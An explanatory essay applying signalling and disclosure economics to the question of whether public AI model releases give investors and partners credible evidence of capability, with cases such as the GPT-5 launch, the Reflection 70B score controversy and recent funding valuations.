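# Public Model Releases as Evidence of AI Capability for Investors and Partners

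## Why investors cannot simply take a developer's word

Companies that develop AI models raise capital from investors, rent or buy computing power from cloud and chip companies, and sell access to their models to businesses and the public. In each case, the developer knows more about its models than the other side does. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and since the 1970s they have studied how the better-informed side can get the other side to believe it.

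A public release narrows the gap by letting outsiders try the model for themselves. The developer makes the model available to any customer or programmer through a product, through a programming interface that lets other software call it, or as an open-weight release, in which anyone may download the model's trained parameters and run them. People disagree about how much this matters to investors and partners. Some hold that a public release is the best evidence of capability an outsider can get. Others hold that investors rely more on revenue, people and contracts, or that demonstrations, audits and access for a few chosen organisations can serve the same purpose. Each position draws on a small body of economic theory about when a claim deserves belief.

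### What outsiders can and cannot see

A developer's internal models are those it uses or tests but has not released. Policymakers and the public know little about how companies build and evaluate most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and they know least about systems that only the company's own staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that an internal model used for research may be more capable than any the company has released, and that much of what outsiders would want to know about it is a legitimate trade secret.

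Public models can trail a developer's best internal models by months. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4. According to the online essay *Model access for third-parties*, the public could not buy the most powerful internal models at any price in late June 2026. The essay's guess is that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. The interviews in *AI Researchers' Views* suggest the gap could be wider. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant expected developers to train a large model, hold it back, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. If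 that happens, investors could infer only a developer's minimum capability from its released models.

Venture investors buy shares in a private company long before it makes a profit, so most of what they pay for is models that do not exist yet. They therefore care most about the developer's rate of progress. They can ask for a private demonstration, and in the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, its author supposes that a developer raising capital without releasing its best models would have to give one.

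Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October before selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns on the cover that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and reported the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Buyers of the shares are betting on internal work that a prospectus can describe but not demonstrate. The quality of the current models also matters to them. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered poor growth by the company's standards and attributed partly to a period when its models compared less well with others in practical use.

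Cloud and chip companies have to decide years ahead how much capacity to build for a developer, so they need to know what its models cost to run and whether demand will cover that cost. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $141 billion of capital raised. Some of these partners are also owners, since Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares held primarily by strategic business partners. A cloud company that hosts a developer's training runs can see how much computing power they use, but it cannot infer from that how good the resulting model is.

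Large customers want to know whether a model can do their work, how often it fails and what it costs per task. They are better placed than anyone to find out, because they can run a released model on their own tasks. But a customer that signs a multi-year contract, or rebuilds its software around one supplier, is also betting on future models it has not tried.

### Cheap talk

Suppose a developer tells investors that its unreleased model is far ahead of everyone else's. The statement costs nothing to make, and the investors cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard analysis of it. In the paper's model, a sender knows a number that the receiver does not. The sender makes a report, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its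 behaviour alone, the sender divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reveals only which interval the number falls in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the reports can convey.

A small example shows how quickly a developer's talk becomes uninformative as its incentive to exaggerate grows. Suppose a developer's strength lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and an investor wants to stake an amount equal to that strength. The developer wants a stake 0.1 higher than its strength, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred stake. Talk can then convey at most whether the strength is below or above 0.3. The investor stakes 0.15 after a "low" report and 0.65 after a "high" one. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two stakes, so it is indifferent between the reports. Weaker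 developers prefer the low report, and stronger developers prefer the high one. Once the developer wants a stake 0.25 or more above its strength, talk can't convey even this much.

A company raising money usually wants the highest valuation it can get, whatever its true strength. If a particular claim raised the valuation, every developer would make it, and investors would learn nothing from hearing it. Game theorists call this outcome babbling. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that talk between two sides with directly opposed interests is worth no more than babbling. The interests of developers and their partners are less directly opposed, because a developer that exaggerates its growth to a cloud company may end up owing money for capacity it cannot use. Its forecasts to that partner should therefore carry more information than its statements to someone buying shares.

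Reputation also discourages lying, because a developer that expects to raise money again next year has something to lose by it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies the middle ground between cheap talk and perfectly checkable statements, where lying is possible but bigger lies do the sender more harm. For example, a later check might uncover the lie and bring a penalty. Nearly every sender exaggerates, and receivers discount their claims accordingly, so a sender who told the plain truth would be underrated. Receivers can still tell weaker senders apart, because each makes a different claim, but the strongest senders cluster at the top of the scale. Someone choosing among leading AI developers therefore cannot rely on their claims to distinguish them.

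### Signals that cost the weak more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) proposes that employers judge applicants by something that is harder for the less able to do. Suppose some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer cannot tell which is which. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants will not get that much education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and the more productive ones will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y*\* is between 1 and 2. Education then separates the two groups perfectly, even though in this model it teaches them nothing useful to the employer.

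The argument depends on education taking more money or effort for some people than for others. If it took the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. From here on, "signal" means an action that changes what outsiders believe because a weaker developer would not find it worth copying.

A model release can work as a signal in the same way as education, as an example with invented numbers shows. Being thought strong is worth 6 to a developer. Releasing a model costs a strong developer 2, for running the service, testing it and letting competitors study it. It costs a weak developer 7, because users may find out that the model falls short of the developer's claims. The strong developer gains 4 by releasing, while the weak one would lose 1 and so doesn't release. Outsiders can then tell the two apart, which economists call a separating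 outcome.

If the prize rises from 6 to 8, the weak developer gains 1 by releasing too. Investors then can't tell from a release which developer is strong. This is a pooling outcome, in which strong and weak developers act alike. Spence similarly argued that if education pays too well relative to its cost, everyone gets it and it may stop distinguishing strong applicants from weak ones. Spence also described stable job requirements that carry no information, which every applicant meets only because lacking them would look bad. A yearly model launch could become such a requirement.

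Strong and weak developers may also all stay silent. Suppose investors believe that 80% of developers are strong and infer nothing from the absence of a release. A silent developer then gets 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, more than the 4 that a strong one would net by releasing, so nobody releases. If investors instead take silence to mean weakness, the same numbers give the separating outcome, in which strong developers release and net 4 while weak ones stay silent and get nothing. Every developer is then worse off than when all stayed silent, a possibility that Spence also found in the job market. Whether a release works as a signal therefore depends on investors' expectations as well as on its cost.

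Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signalling theory to AI companies' claims of good intentions and argues that declarations cannot serve as signals on their own. The useful test is how hard it would be to send the signal without doing what it stands for, and this test applies equally well to claims of technical strength. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, separates output that AI makes easier to imitate, such as a written application, from evidence that AI does less to replace, such as a supervised work trial. As imitation gets easier, a small improvement in the written output no longer distinguishes anyone, and a large enough improvement may not be worth making, so able and less able people submit the same thing. Vaccari's model concerns people demonstrating their ability, but an AI company's technical write-up resembles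 the written application, and a test supervised by the buyer resembles the work trial.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

A claim can be credible without a costly signal if the listener, or someone the listener trusts, can check it. Information that can be checked in this way is called verifiable disclosure. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) contrasts a seller who states a diamond's weight with a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Anyone with a scale can check the diamond's weight, but the doctor's claim is hard to check because it is unclear what "best" means. "Our model leads the world" is like the doctor's claim, while a stated score on a named test, under conditions that someone else can reproduce, is closer to the diamond seller's.

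When such disclosure is free, the theory predicts that sellers will reveal everything. Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore states the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them. The buyer treats anything left out with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

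In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith uses student grades to explain what economists call unraveling. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing their grades too. That lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, which leads the next group to reveal theirs, and so on to the bottom. By the same reasoning, investors should read an AI developer's silence about an internal model as a sign of weakness.

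Milgrom's argument about disclosure explicitly assumes that communication costs nothing and that the listener can tell when something has been withheld. Often neither assumption holds for AI developers.

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, as Smith describes it, a firm discloses only if its true value, minus the cost of disclosing, exceeds the price it would get by staying silent. If firms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and disclosure costs 2, firms worth more than 4 disclose and the rest stay silent. Investors value a silent firm at 2, the average of everything below 4, so a firm worth exactly 4 is left with 2 whether or not it discloses. At a cost of 3 the threshold rises to 6, and at a cost of 5 nobody discloses. The silent firms then include mediocre ones as well as bad ones, and an investor who assumed the worst would undervalue many of them. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary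 Disclosure*, notes Verrecchia's later finding that withholding more precise information hurts a firm more, which lowers the threshold. Silence should therefore be more damaging where a precise, accepted test exists.

Disclosure harms an AI developer mainly through what rivals learn. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages competitors, which a firm is happy to publish, from good news that encourages them, which it has reason to hide. Proof that a new training method works can encourage rivals because they learn where to look. A developer that shows enough to convince a buyer may also have given the idea away, a paradox the economist Kenneth Arrow described. The harm can shrink as a secret ages. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, suggests that this lowers the threshold for disclosure and may help explain why companies report some news late. A developer might then describe last year's internal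 model freely while saying nothing about this year's.

In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs every firm the same amount, an assumption that economists often criticise. It fits AI badly, since the developer with the best secret has the most to lose by revealing it. Smith mentions 1990 work by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news may lead another party to act in a way that harms the firm, and in some outcomes the firm discloses only middling results. Both the strongest and the weakest developers could then stay silent.

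Milgrom's other condition fails because outsiders often do not know whether there is anything to withhold. In a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, a manager may have no news and cannot prove it, so investors cannot tell managers with no news from those withholding bad news. If values again run from 0 to 10 and there is an even chance that the firm has nothing to report, firms with results below about 4.1 keep quiet, and investors value any silent firm at about 4.1. An AI developer that says nothing about its next model may have a disappointing one, or may not have finished training it.

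A costly signal is different from checkable evidence, and Grossman explicitly contrasts his account with Spence's. Signalling depends on buyers knowing how the action and quality go together across many sellers, while disclosure can work with a single seller, through what buyers infer from anything short of the full truth. A lavish launch event is expensive, but a weak developer can hire the same hall at the same price, and the audience can't check anything. A test by a trusted outsider may cost very little and still show whether a claim is true. A public release is both expensive and checkable, so it is easy to attribute persuasive power to the expense when it really comes from the checking.

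### When a false claim pays

A simple condition keeps the two apart. It is an illustration and comes from none of the papers above, though its reasoning follows Kartik's idea of a lie that a later check may expose. Let *G* be what a developer gains if outsiders believe it is strong. Let *q* be the exposure probability, the chance that a false claim comes to light through a given channel, and *F* the penalty if it does. Let *c* be the cost of using the channel, which honest and dishonest developers pay alike. A weak developer that claims to be strong gets *G* with probability 1 − *q*, pays *F* with probability *q*, and pays *c* regardless. The false claim does not pay when

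(1 − *q*)*G* − *qF* − *c* < 0.

A developer gains from making a true claim when *G* exceeds *c* and nobody mistakes the claim for a false one. When both conditions hold, a channel lets outsiders tell strong developers from weak ones.

The earlier release example fits this form with *G* = 6, *F* = 4, *c* = 2 and *q* = 0.5. The false claim then returns 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, the same loss as before. The weak developer's cost of 7 is the 2 that everyone pays plus 5 in expected damage from exposure. The following results keep *G* and *F* fixed and change the channel.

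| Channel | *q* | *c* | False claim returns | True claim returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Expensive launch that nobody can test | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Release with an even chance of exposure | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Free check that always catches a false claim | 1 | 0 | −4 | 6 |

Spending alone does not separate strong developers from weak ones here. If a weak developer had no chance of being exposed, the cost *c* would have to exceed the gain *G* to deter it, and a strong developer would not pay that much either.

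Rearranging the condition gives *q* > (*G* − *c*)/(*G* + *F*). With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.4. If the gain from being believed grows tenfold, to 60, and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to about 0.91. A channel that was good enough for a small funding round may therefore be far too weak for one worth tens of billions of dollars, unless the penalty grows with the gain.

The condition applies only if a developer caught in a false claim loses the whole gain. If the claim is exposed only after the developer has received the money, and the developer keeps it, the false claim returns *G* − *qF* − *c*. In the release example that is 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, so lying is profitable again. The value of *q* also varies within a channel. A bank that runs a model on its own back-office work for three months is much more likely to catch an exaggeration than a fund that watches the developer's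 staff use the same model for an hour.

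## The view that a public release is the best evidence

People who regard a public release as the best evidence of capability base their view on the developer's loss of control over testing. Thousands of people, most with no tie to the developer, use the model for their own work, and the developer cannot know in advance what they will ask of it. A bank that tries a model on its own back-office work, by comparison, is a single tester with a single kind of task. A developer can also prepare for a test it has chosen, and few people need ever hear about a private demonstration that goes badly. It loses both protections once anyone can use the model and post the results.

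When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025) assumed that a public release is the best evidence of a model's capability. It said that whether GPT-5 put OpenAI back in the lead would become clear over the following days and weeks, as researchers tested it against rival models.

### How a release exposes weakness

If *G* = 6, *c* = 2 and *F* = 0 in the earlier condition under which a false claim fails, a developer caught exaggerating pays no penalty but does not collect the gain. A false claim then returns 6(1 − *q*) − 2, which is negative once *q* exceeds two thirds, while a true claim returns 4. Both developers pay the same 2 to release, so in Spence's model the release would not separate the strong developer from the weak one. Here it does, because the weak developer is less likely to collect the gain.

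A large number of testers makes a high *q* plausible. Suppose each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a serious shortfall and convincing others of it. The chance that at least one of *n* testers succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which passes two thirds at about 1,100 testers. Real users are less independent, since many try the same puzzles, but there are far more of them. GPT-5 went into ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users, according to Roytburg (2025) in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

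The argument works best for large exaggerations, because users may never notice that a model is slightly worse than its developer suggested. It also holds only if the exaggeration is exposed before an investor commits money, so an investor who wants to use a release as evidence has to wait for the reaction to it.

Users can also misjudge a good model, so let *r* be the chance that they judge a true claim to be false. By the same algebra, a developer gains from a true claim only if *r* is below (*G* − *c*)/(*G* + *F*), the same threshold that *q* must exceed. With *q* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.1, a weak developer loses 0.2 by releasing and a strong one gains 3.4.

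A release can inform investors even when every developer makes one, perhaps because customers expect a new model each year. Investors then learn nothing from the decision to release, but they can still learn from the model's reception. With the same *q* and *r*, strong developers get a good reception 90% of the time and weak ones 30%. If an investor initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be strong or weak, a good reception raises the estimated probability that it is strong from 50% to 75%, and a bad one lowers it to 12.5%.

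### What a release costs

The first expense of a public release is computing power. About a week after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that traffic through its programming interface had doubled in 48 hours and that "We're out of GPUs", the chips that run the models. Futurism's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI screwed up* pointed out that outsiders had to take his word for this. A strong model attracts more use, so its developer has a bigger computing bill, although paying customers cover some of it. But a release is harder on the developer of a weak model if the model reached its claimed level by using far more computing power on each answer, because the developer can afford that for an afternoon's demonstration but not for millions of users.

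Imitation is harder to recover from. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a public release gives competitors access to those outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They allegedly concentrated on the abilities that set Claude apart, such as coding and using software tools. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

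Anthropic has an interest in this story, since it competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports. But other evidence also suggests that the practice is widespread. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples, which they used to improve an Alibaba model. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, according to the review. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, citing engineering, algorithms,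 data and model design as other causes.

However large this loss is, it falls mainly on strong developers, because competitors have little reason to set up thousands of fake accounts to copy a mediocre model. Strong developers also give away more through ordinary use of their releases than developers that are behind. Competitors learn what is now possible and at what price, and they can use a good coding model in their own research.

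Public disappointment is the only cost of release that reliably falls harder on weak developers. Two of the main costs fall harder on strong ones, which makes it difficult to defend release as a costly signal of the kind Spence described. Suppose a release is worth 6 to a strong developer, and copying raises its cost from 2 to 5. The developer still releases and nets 1, but if the cost goes above 6, it keeps the model to itself. The case for release is therefore weakest where rivals can copy a lead quickly.

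### The reception of GPT-5

GPT-5 shows how much a release can damage a developer's reputation. At the launch on August 7, 2025, Altman compared using it to talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Investors were part of the audience, and The Week's *GPT-5* reported the view that OpenAI needed to show them and its partners some progress before its employees sold shares.

Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, writes in *GPT-5* that users were posting errors within hours. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. The fall is weaker evidence against GPT-5 than it looks, because the bet depended on a particular leaderboard, used a scoring option that was not the default, and gave Google the win in a tie. *GPT-5s Are Alive* explains these rules but still counts the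 fall as bad news, because bettors knew them and had expected GPT-5 to come first anyway.

The same essay collects early outside tests, which had mixed results. GPT-5 took first place on that leaderboard under its default settings. When the research group Epoch AI tested how well models fix real software faults, GPT-5 scored 59% at a medium setting and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 63%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5 second to xAI's Grok 4 on a set of hard science questions and first on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. The newsletter Understanding AI judged that GPT-5 matched or beat everything else on the market but fell short of the breakthrough people expected from the name. The release lowered people's opinion of OpenAI, which had been too high.

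It probably brought it down too far. GPT-5 was several models, and in ChatGPT, software called a router chose which one answered each question. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many users had assumed it was a single model. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, as saying that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. GPT-5 led Artificial Analysis's ranking at its highest setting but ranked below GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, at its lowest. Many people who thought they had tested OpenAI's best model had tested a much cheaper one. In the terms used above, the router raised *r*.

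Other complaints had little to do with capability. According to Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, users found the new model cold, and more than 4,000 signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, its predecessor in ChatGPT. Newport's title shows how much people read into one launch. OpenAI and its competitors have released far stronger models since. An investor using the reception as evidence would have done better to ignore the first weekend's reactions and wait for tests that specified the model version.

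### Product, programming interface and open weights

The router problem was specific to models released through a product, where users see answers but often cannot tell which model produced them. The developer can also change the product's models overnight, as OpenAI did when it introduced GPT-5 and again when it restored GPT-4o.

A programming interface is better for testing. Testers can pick a version by name, fix its settings, send it a thousand questions and repeat the test next month, but they must still trust the provider to run the version they named. With open weights, testers run the model on their own machines, so nobody can substitute a different one partway through.

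| What an outsider wants to know | Product | Programming interface | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it help with my work? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with suitable hardware |
| Which model answered? | Often unclear | The developer's label | Known exactly |
| Will a repeat test use the same model? | No guarantee | While the developer keeps that version | Yes, indefinitely |
| What does it take to run? | Hidden | Price and speed only | Measurable |
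| What did it cost to train? | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Reflection 70B shows what the last column adds. Matt Shumer, who ran a small company called HyperWrite, announced the model on September 5, 2024. He said he had made "the world's top open-source model" by improving Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B, and he published scores to support this. Iaso, writing about the affair, says high scores tempt a start-up in his position because they attract attention, which brings in investors, whose money it needs to train anything at all.

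Because the weights were public, others could run the model. On September 7 Artificial Analysis reported the model's score on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The published weights scored about the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer said he had improved, according to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B’s performance questioned, accused of fraud*. Shumer replied that the files had been damaged during the upload. Artificial Analysis then tried his private API and still could not match his scores, according to Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false*. On September 10 he apologised for getting ahead of himself.

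Some of the interface's answers seemed to refer to Claude, and users accused the developers of passing questions to Anthropic's model and presenting the replies as their own. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and run the interface, denied this in a report published almost a month after the launch, which VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) quotes at length. Chaudhary blamed a fault in the evaluation code for some of the inflated scores. In his new results, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, and the score on school-level arithmetic problems fell from 99.2% to 95.2%. Two of the six scores rose slightly. He also conceded that the developers should not have launched without testing or made such "tall claims".

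Chaudhary published the weights, training data and code so that others could check the new numbers. The release could not prove what had been running behind the interface in September. One Reddit user observed that a month was long enough to train a new model that imitated the odd behaviour. Outsiders can check open weights themselves, but they have to trust the developer about whether an earlier service used the same file.

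The first contradiction came after two days, faster than most investors could complete a funding round, and from people the developer had neither hired nor chosen. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, was pleased that so many of them had demanded the weights and tried to reproduce the results, which she called "science acting correctly". The case supports the view well, but it was an easy one because the gap between claim and performance was wide and showed up on a standard test.

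### Launch material as advertising

Sceptics object that a launch is advertising. A developer picks the tests it reports and the rivals it compares itself with, and it wants to impress customers and investors. For example, *GPT-5s Are Alive* criticises OpenAI's GPT-5 launch material for including no scores for other companies' models, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* describes some of the material's performance graphs as misleading.

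These are good reasons to distrust the announcement, but the model is released with it, so anyone can rerun the tests or choose different ones. This should also make developers more honest in their announcements, because they know that somebody will check. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the developer's reported score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own measurement. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and the largest overstatement was 2.8 percentage points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

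The comparison is consistent with the idea that checking deters exaggeration, but it cannot prove it. Epoch's margins of error were wide enough that a developer could have added three points without being caught. All the models were public, so their scores could not be compared with those of unreleased models, which might have been less accurate. Only the wider use that follows a release, not an accurate score on one test, can address the complaint that developers choose which tests to report.

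### What a release leaves hidden

A release provides good evidence about one model, but investors often want to know about other things, such as the developer's finances. The price customers see may be below the cost of running the model, so a popular release can lose more money than an unpopular one. If the weights are open, outsiders can estimate the running cost, but they can't learn from the weights what the developer spent on training or failed experiments.

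The developer's internal models stay hidden as well. Roytburg reports that soon after GPT-5 came out, Altman told journalists OpenAI had better models that it lacked the capacity to offer. He also wrote that the company could release "much, much smarter models", and that with GPT-5 it had aimed mainly for usefulness and a low price. *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that anyone who treated GPT-5 as the best OpenAI could do might be badly mistaken. That may be right, but outsiders could not check Altman's statements by using GPT-5, and OpenAI had a strong reason to make them because the launch had just disappointed people. The release showed investors the minimum OpenAI could do, but they had to rely on claims they could not verify for anything beyond that.

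Distillation makes even that minimum harder to interpret. A model trained partly on a rival's answers can do what users see it do, but its developer may still be unable to make the next advance alone, and a venture investor is paying for that advance. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that developers who rely too heavily on this method could end up waiting for breakthroughs by the companies they copy.

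## The view that revenue, people and contracts matter more

A venture investor funding a developer's next advance can learn only so much from the model the developer has already released. People who doubt that releases matter most to investors point to the sales growth, staff, and customer and supplier contracts that a developer discloses when it raises money. A company that renews a large contract has usually tried the model on its own work, so sales reflect thousands of tests that an investor could never run. Investors can also learn from sales, but not from test scores, how much customers will pay.

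### Revenue and valuations

In March, OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed $122 billion and said it was taking in $2 billion a month. Two months later, Anthropic announced a $65 billion round and said its run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $47 billion. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) lists these rounds alongside earlier ones. The last column below divides each valuation by a year's revenue at the reported pace.

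| Round | Raised | Valuation | Reported revenue | Valuation / yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Run rate over $5 billion | Under 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Run rate of $14 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion committed | $852 billion | About $2 billion a month | About 36 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Run rate over $47 billion | Under 21 |

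Anthropic's funding rounds fit this view well. Its revenue run rate had grown more than tenfold a year for three years by February, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). The run rate then more than tripled by May, and the valuation rose with it, though more slowly, by 2.5-fold.

OpenAI's round fits less well. Its run rate was about half of Anthropic's, but its valuation was 88% of Anthropic's, so investors must have been paying for something besides current sales. That may have been OpenAI's reach. The company reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, only about 50 million of whom subscribed.

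Anthropic's announcement quotes four of its lead investors, none of whom cited a test score or a ranking. Altimeter's Brad Gerstner mentioned large-scale adoption by demanding organisations, Greenoaks' Neil Mehta mentioned the researchers and the company's culture, and Sequoia's Alfred Lin mentioned the businesses that use Claude for complex work. Dragoneer's Marc Stad called the technological progress "breathtaking". Companies choose the quotations in their own announcements, so these are weak evidence of how the investors made their decisions.

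### Why the revenue figures are hard to compare

None of the revenue figures in the table is audited annual revenue. A run rate overstates what a fast-growing company has earned so far. If a company's run rate grows at a constant percentage rate from $1 billion to $10 billion over a year, the company takes in about $3.9 billion that year. Fortune's (2026) figure of $10 billion for Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 is therefore consistent with a Reuters report, cited by Peterson, that its revenue for all of 2025 was just under $4.6 billion.

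The two companies may also count sales differently. Anthropic sells partly through cloud companies, which keep a share of what customers pay, and it counts the full payment as revenue. A developer that counted only what it received would report less from the same sales. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, which kept about 16% of those sales, or less than 8% of Anthropic's total revenue. That is small compared with the gap between run-rate and annual revenue. Peterson found too little public information to put both companies' figures on the same basis.

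Some of Anthropic's customers also own part of it. In *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimates that Amazon and Google could account for 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue. A customer that owns shares gains when the valuation rises, so its spending is weaker evidence about the model than spending by a customer with no stake. After removing these sales and the cloud companies' share of the rest, Rolfes puts the May run rate at $25 billion to $35 billion.

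Revenue is also a poor guide to profit. Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was more than $8 billion, nearly twice its revenue. Rolfes reports that the company spent 71 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. An investor would want to know that trend even more than total sales, and nobody could work it out by using Claude.

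### What the prices assume

Peterson works backwards from the valuations. The method treats the announced price as the value of the company's future cash and asks how much revenue it would need in ten years to justify that price. In the main case, revenue grows by the same percentage every year, and investors want a return of 15% a year. The share of revenue left as cash after all costs, taxes and investment starts at −10% and rises evenly to 25%. After year ten, cash grows 2% a year for ever. If *R*ₜ is revenue in year *t* and *m*ₜ is the share left as cash, the price *P* must satisfy

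*P* = Σ *m*ₜ*R*ₜ / 1.15ᵗ + 1.02 × *m*₁₀*R*₁₀ / (0.13 × 1.15¹⁰),

where the sum runs over the first ten years and 0.13 is the 15% return minus the 2% growth.

To justify its price, OpenAI would need revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten, of which about $330 billion would be left as cash. All the cash it generated after that would be worth about $2.6 trillion in year ten, or $640 billion today. Three quarters of OpenAI's price therefore depends on what happens more than ten years from now. The required revenue depends heavily on the assumptions.

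| Assumptions | OpenAI, year-ten revenue | Anthropic, year-ten revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 15% return, 25% left as cash (reference case) | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| 15% return, 40% left as cash | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 10% return, 25% left as cash | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10% return, 40% left as cash (favourable case) | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| Reference case, with cash after year ten worth half as much | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion |

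In the reference case, OpenAI's revenue must grow 49% a year for ten years and Anthropic's 41%. In the favourable case, the rates are 31% and 23%.

By a rough calculation, today's business could support only a small part of either company's valuation. If OpenAI's sales stayed at $24 billion a year and it kept 40% of them as cash for ever, the company would be worth $96 billion to an investor who wants a 10% annual return. That is about 11% of its March valuation. The same calculation for Anthropic gives 19% of its May valuation. Present capability alone therefore cannot justify either price. Investors must be expecting better models, far wider use of the current ones, or income from other businesses. Peterson considers the last possibility at length, including royalties on drugs that AI helps to discover.

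In the model, a developer's current revenue also hardly affects its price. Doubling both companies' starting sales lowers the revenue they need in year ten by only 2% to 3%. A sensible investor would therefore value a developer's current sales mainly as a clue to how long it can keep growing.

Peterson does not claim to know what investors believed, and they may have paid too much. The headline valuations may also be too high, because they apply the price of the newest shares, which may carry extra protections, to every share. Using different assumptions, Rolfes reached a similar conclusion, that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue as early as 2030 to be worth $965 billion. In Rolfes's central scenario, the company was worth $550 billion to $875 billion, less than the valuation investors had just paid.

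### Test leads and switching costs

Rolfes scores AI companies on capital efficiency, revenue quality, independence in computing, governance and the durability of their advantages, with no separate category for capability. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software work, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Rolfes gave that lead little lasting value. Rolfes puts the half-life of leads on such tests at six to twelve months, while customers' switching costs persist. Taken literally, that half-life would shrink a 10.6-point lead to less than three points within two years.

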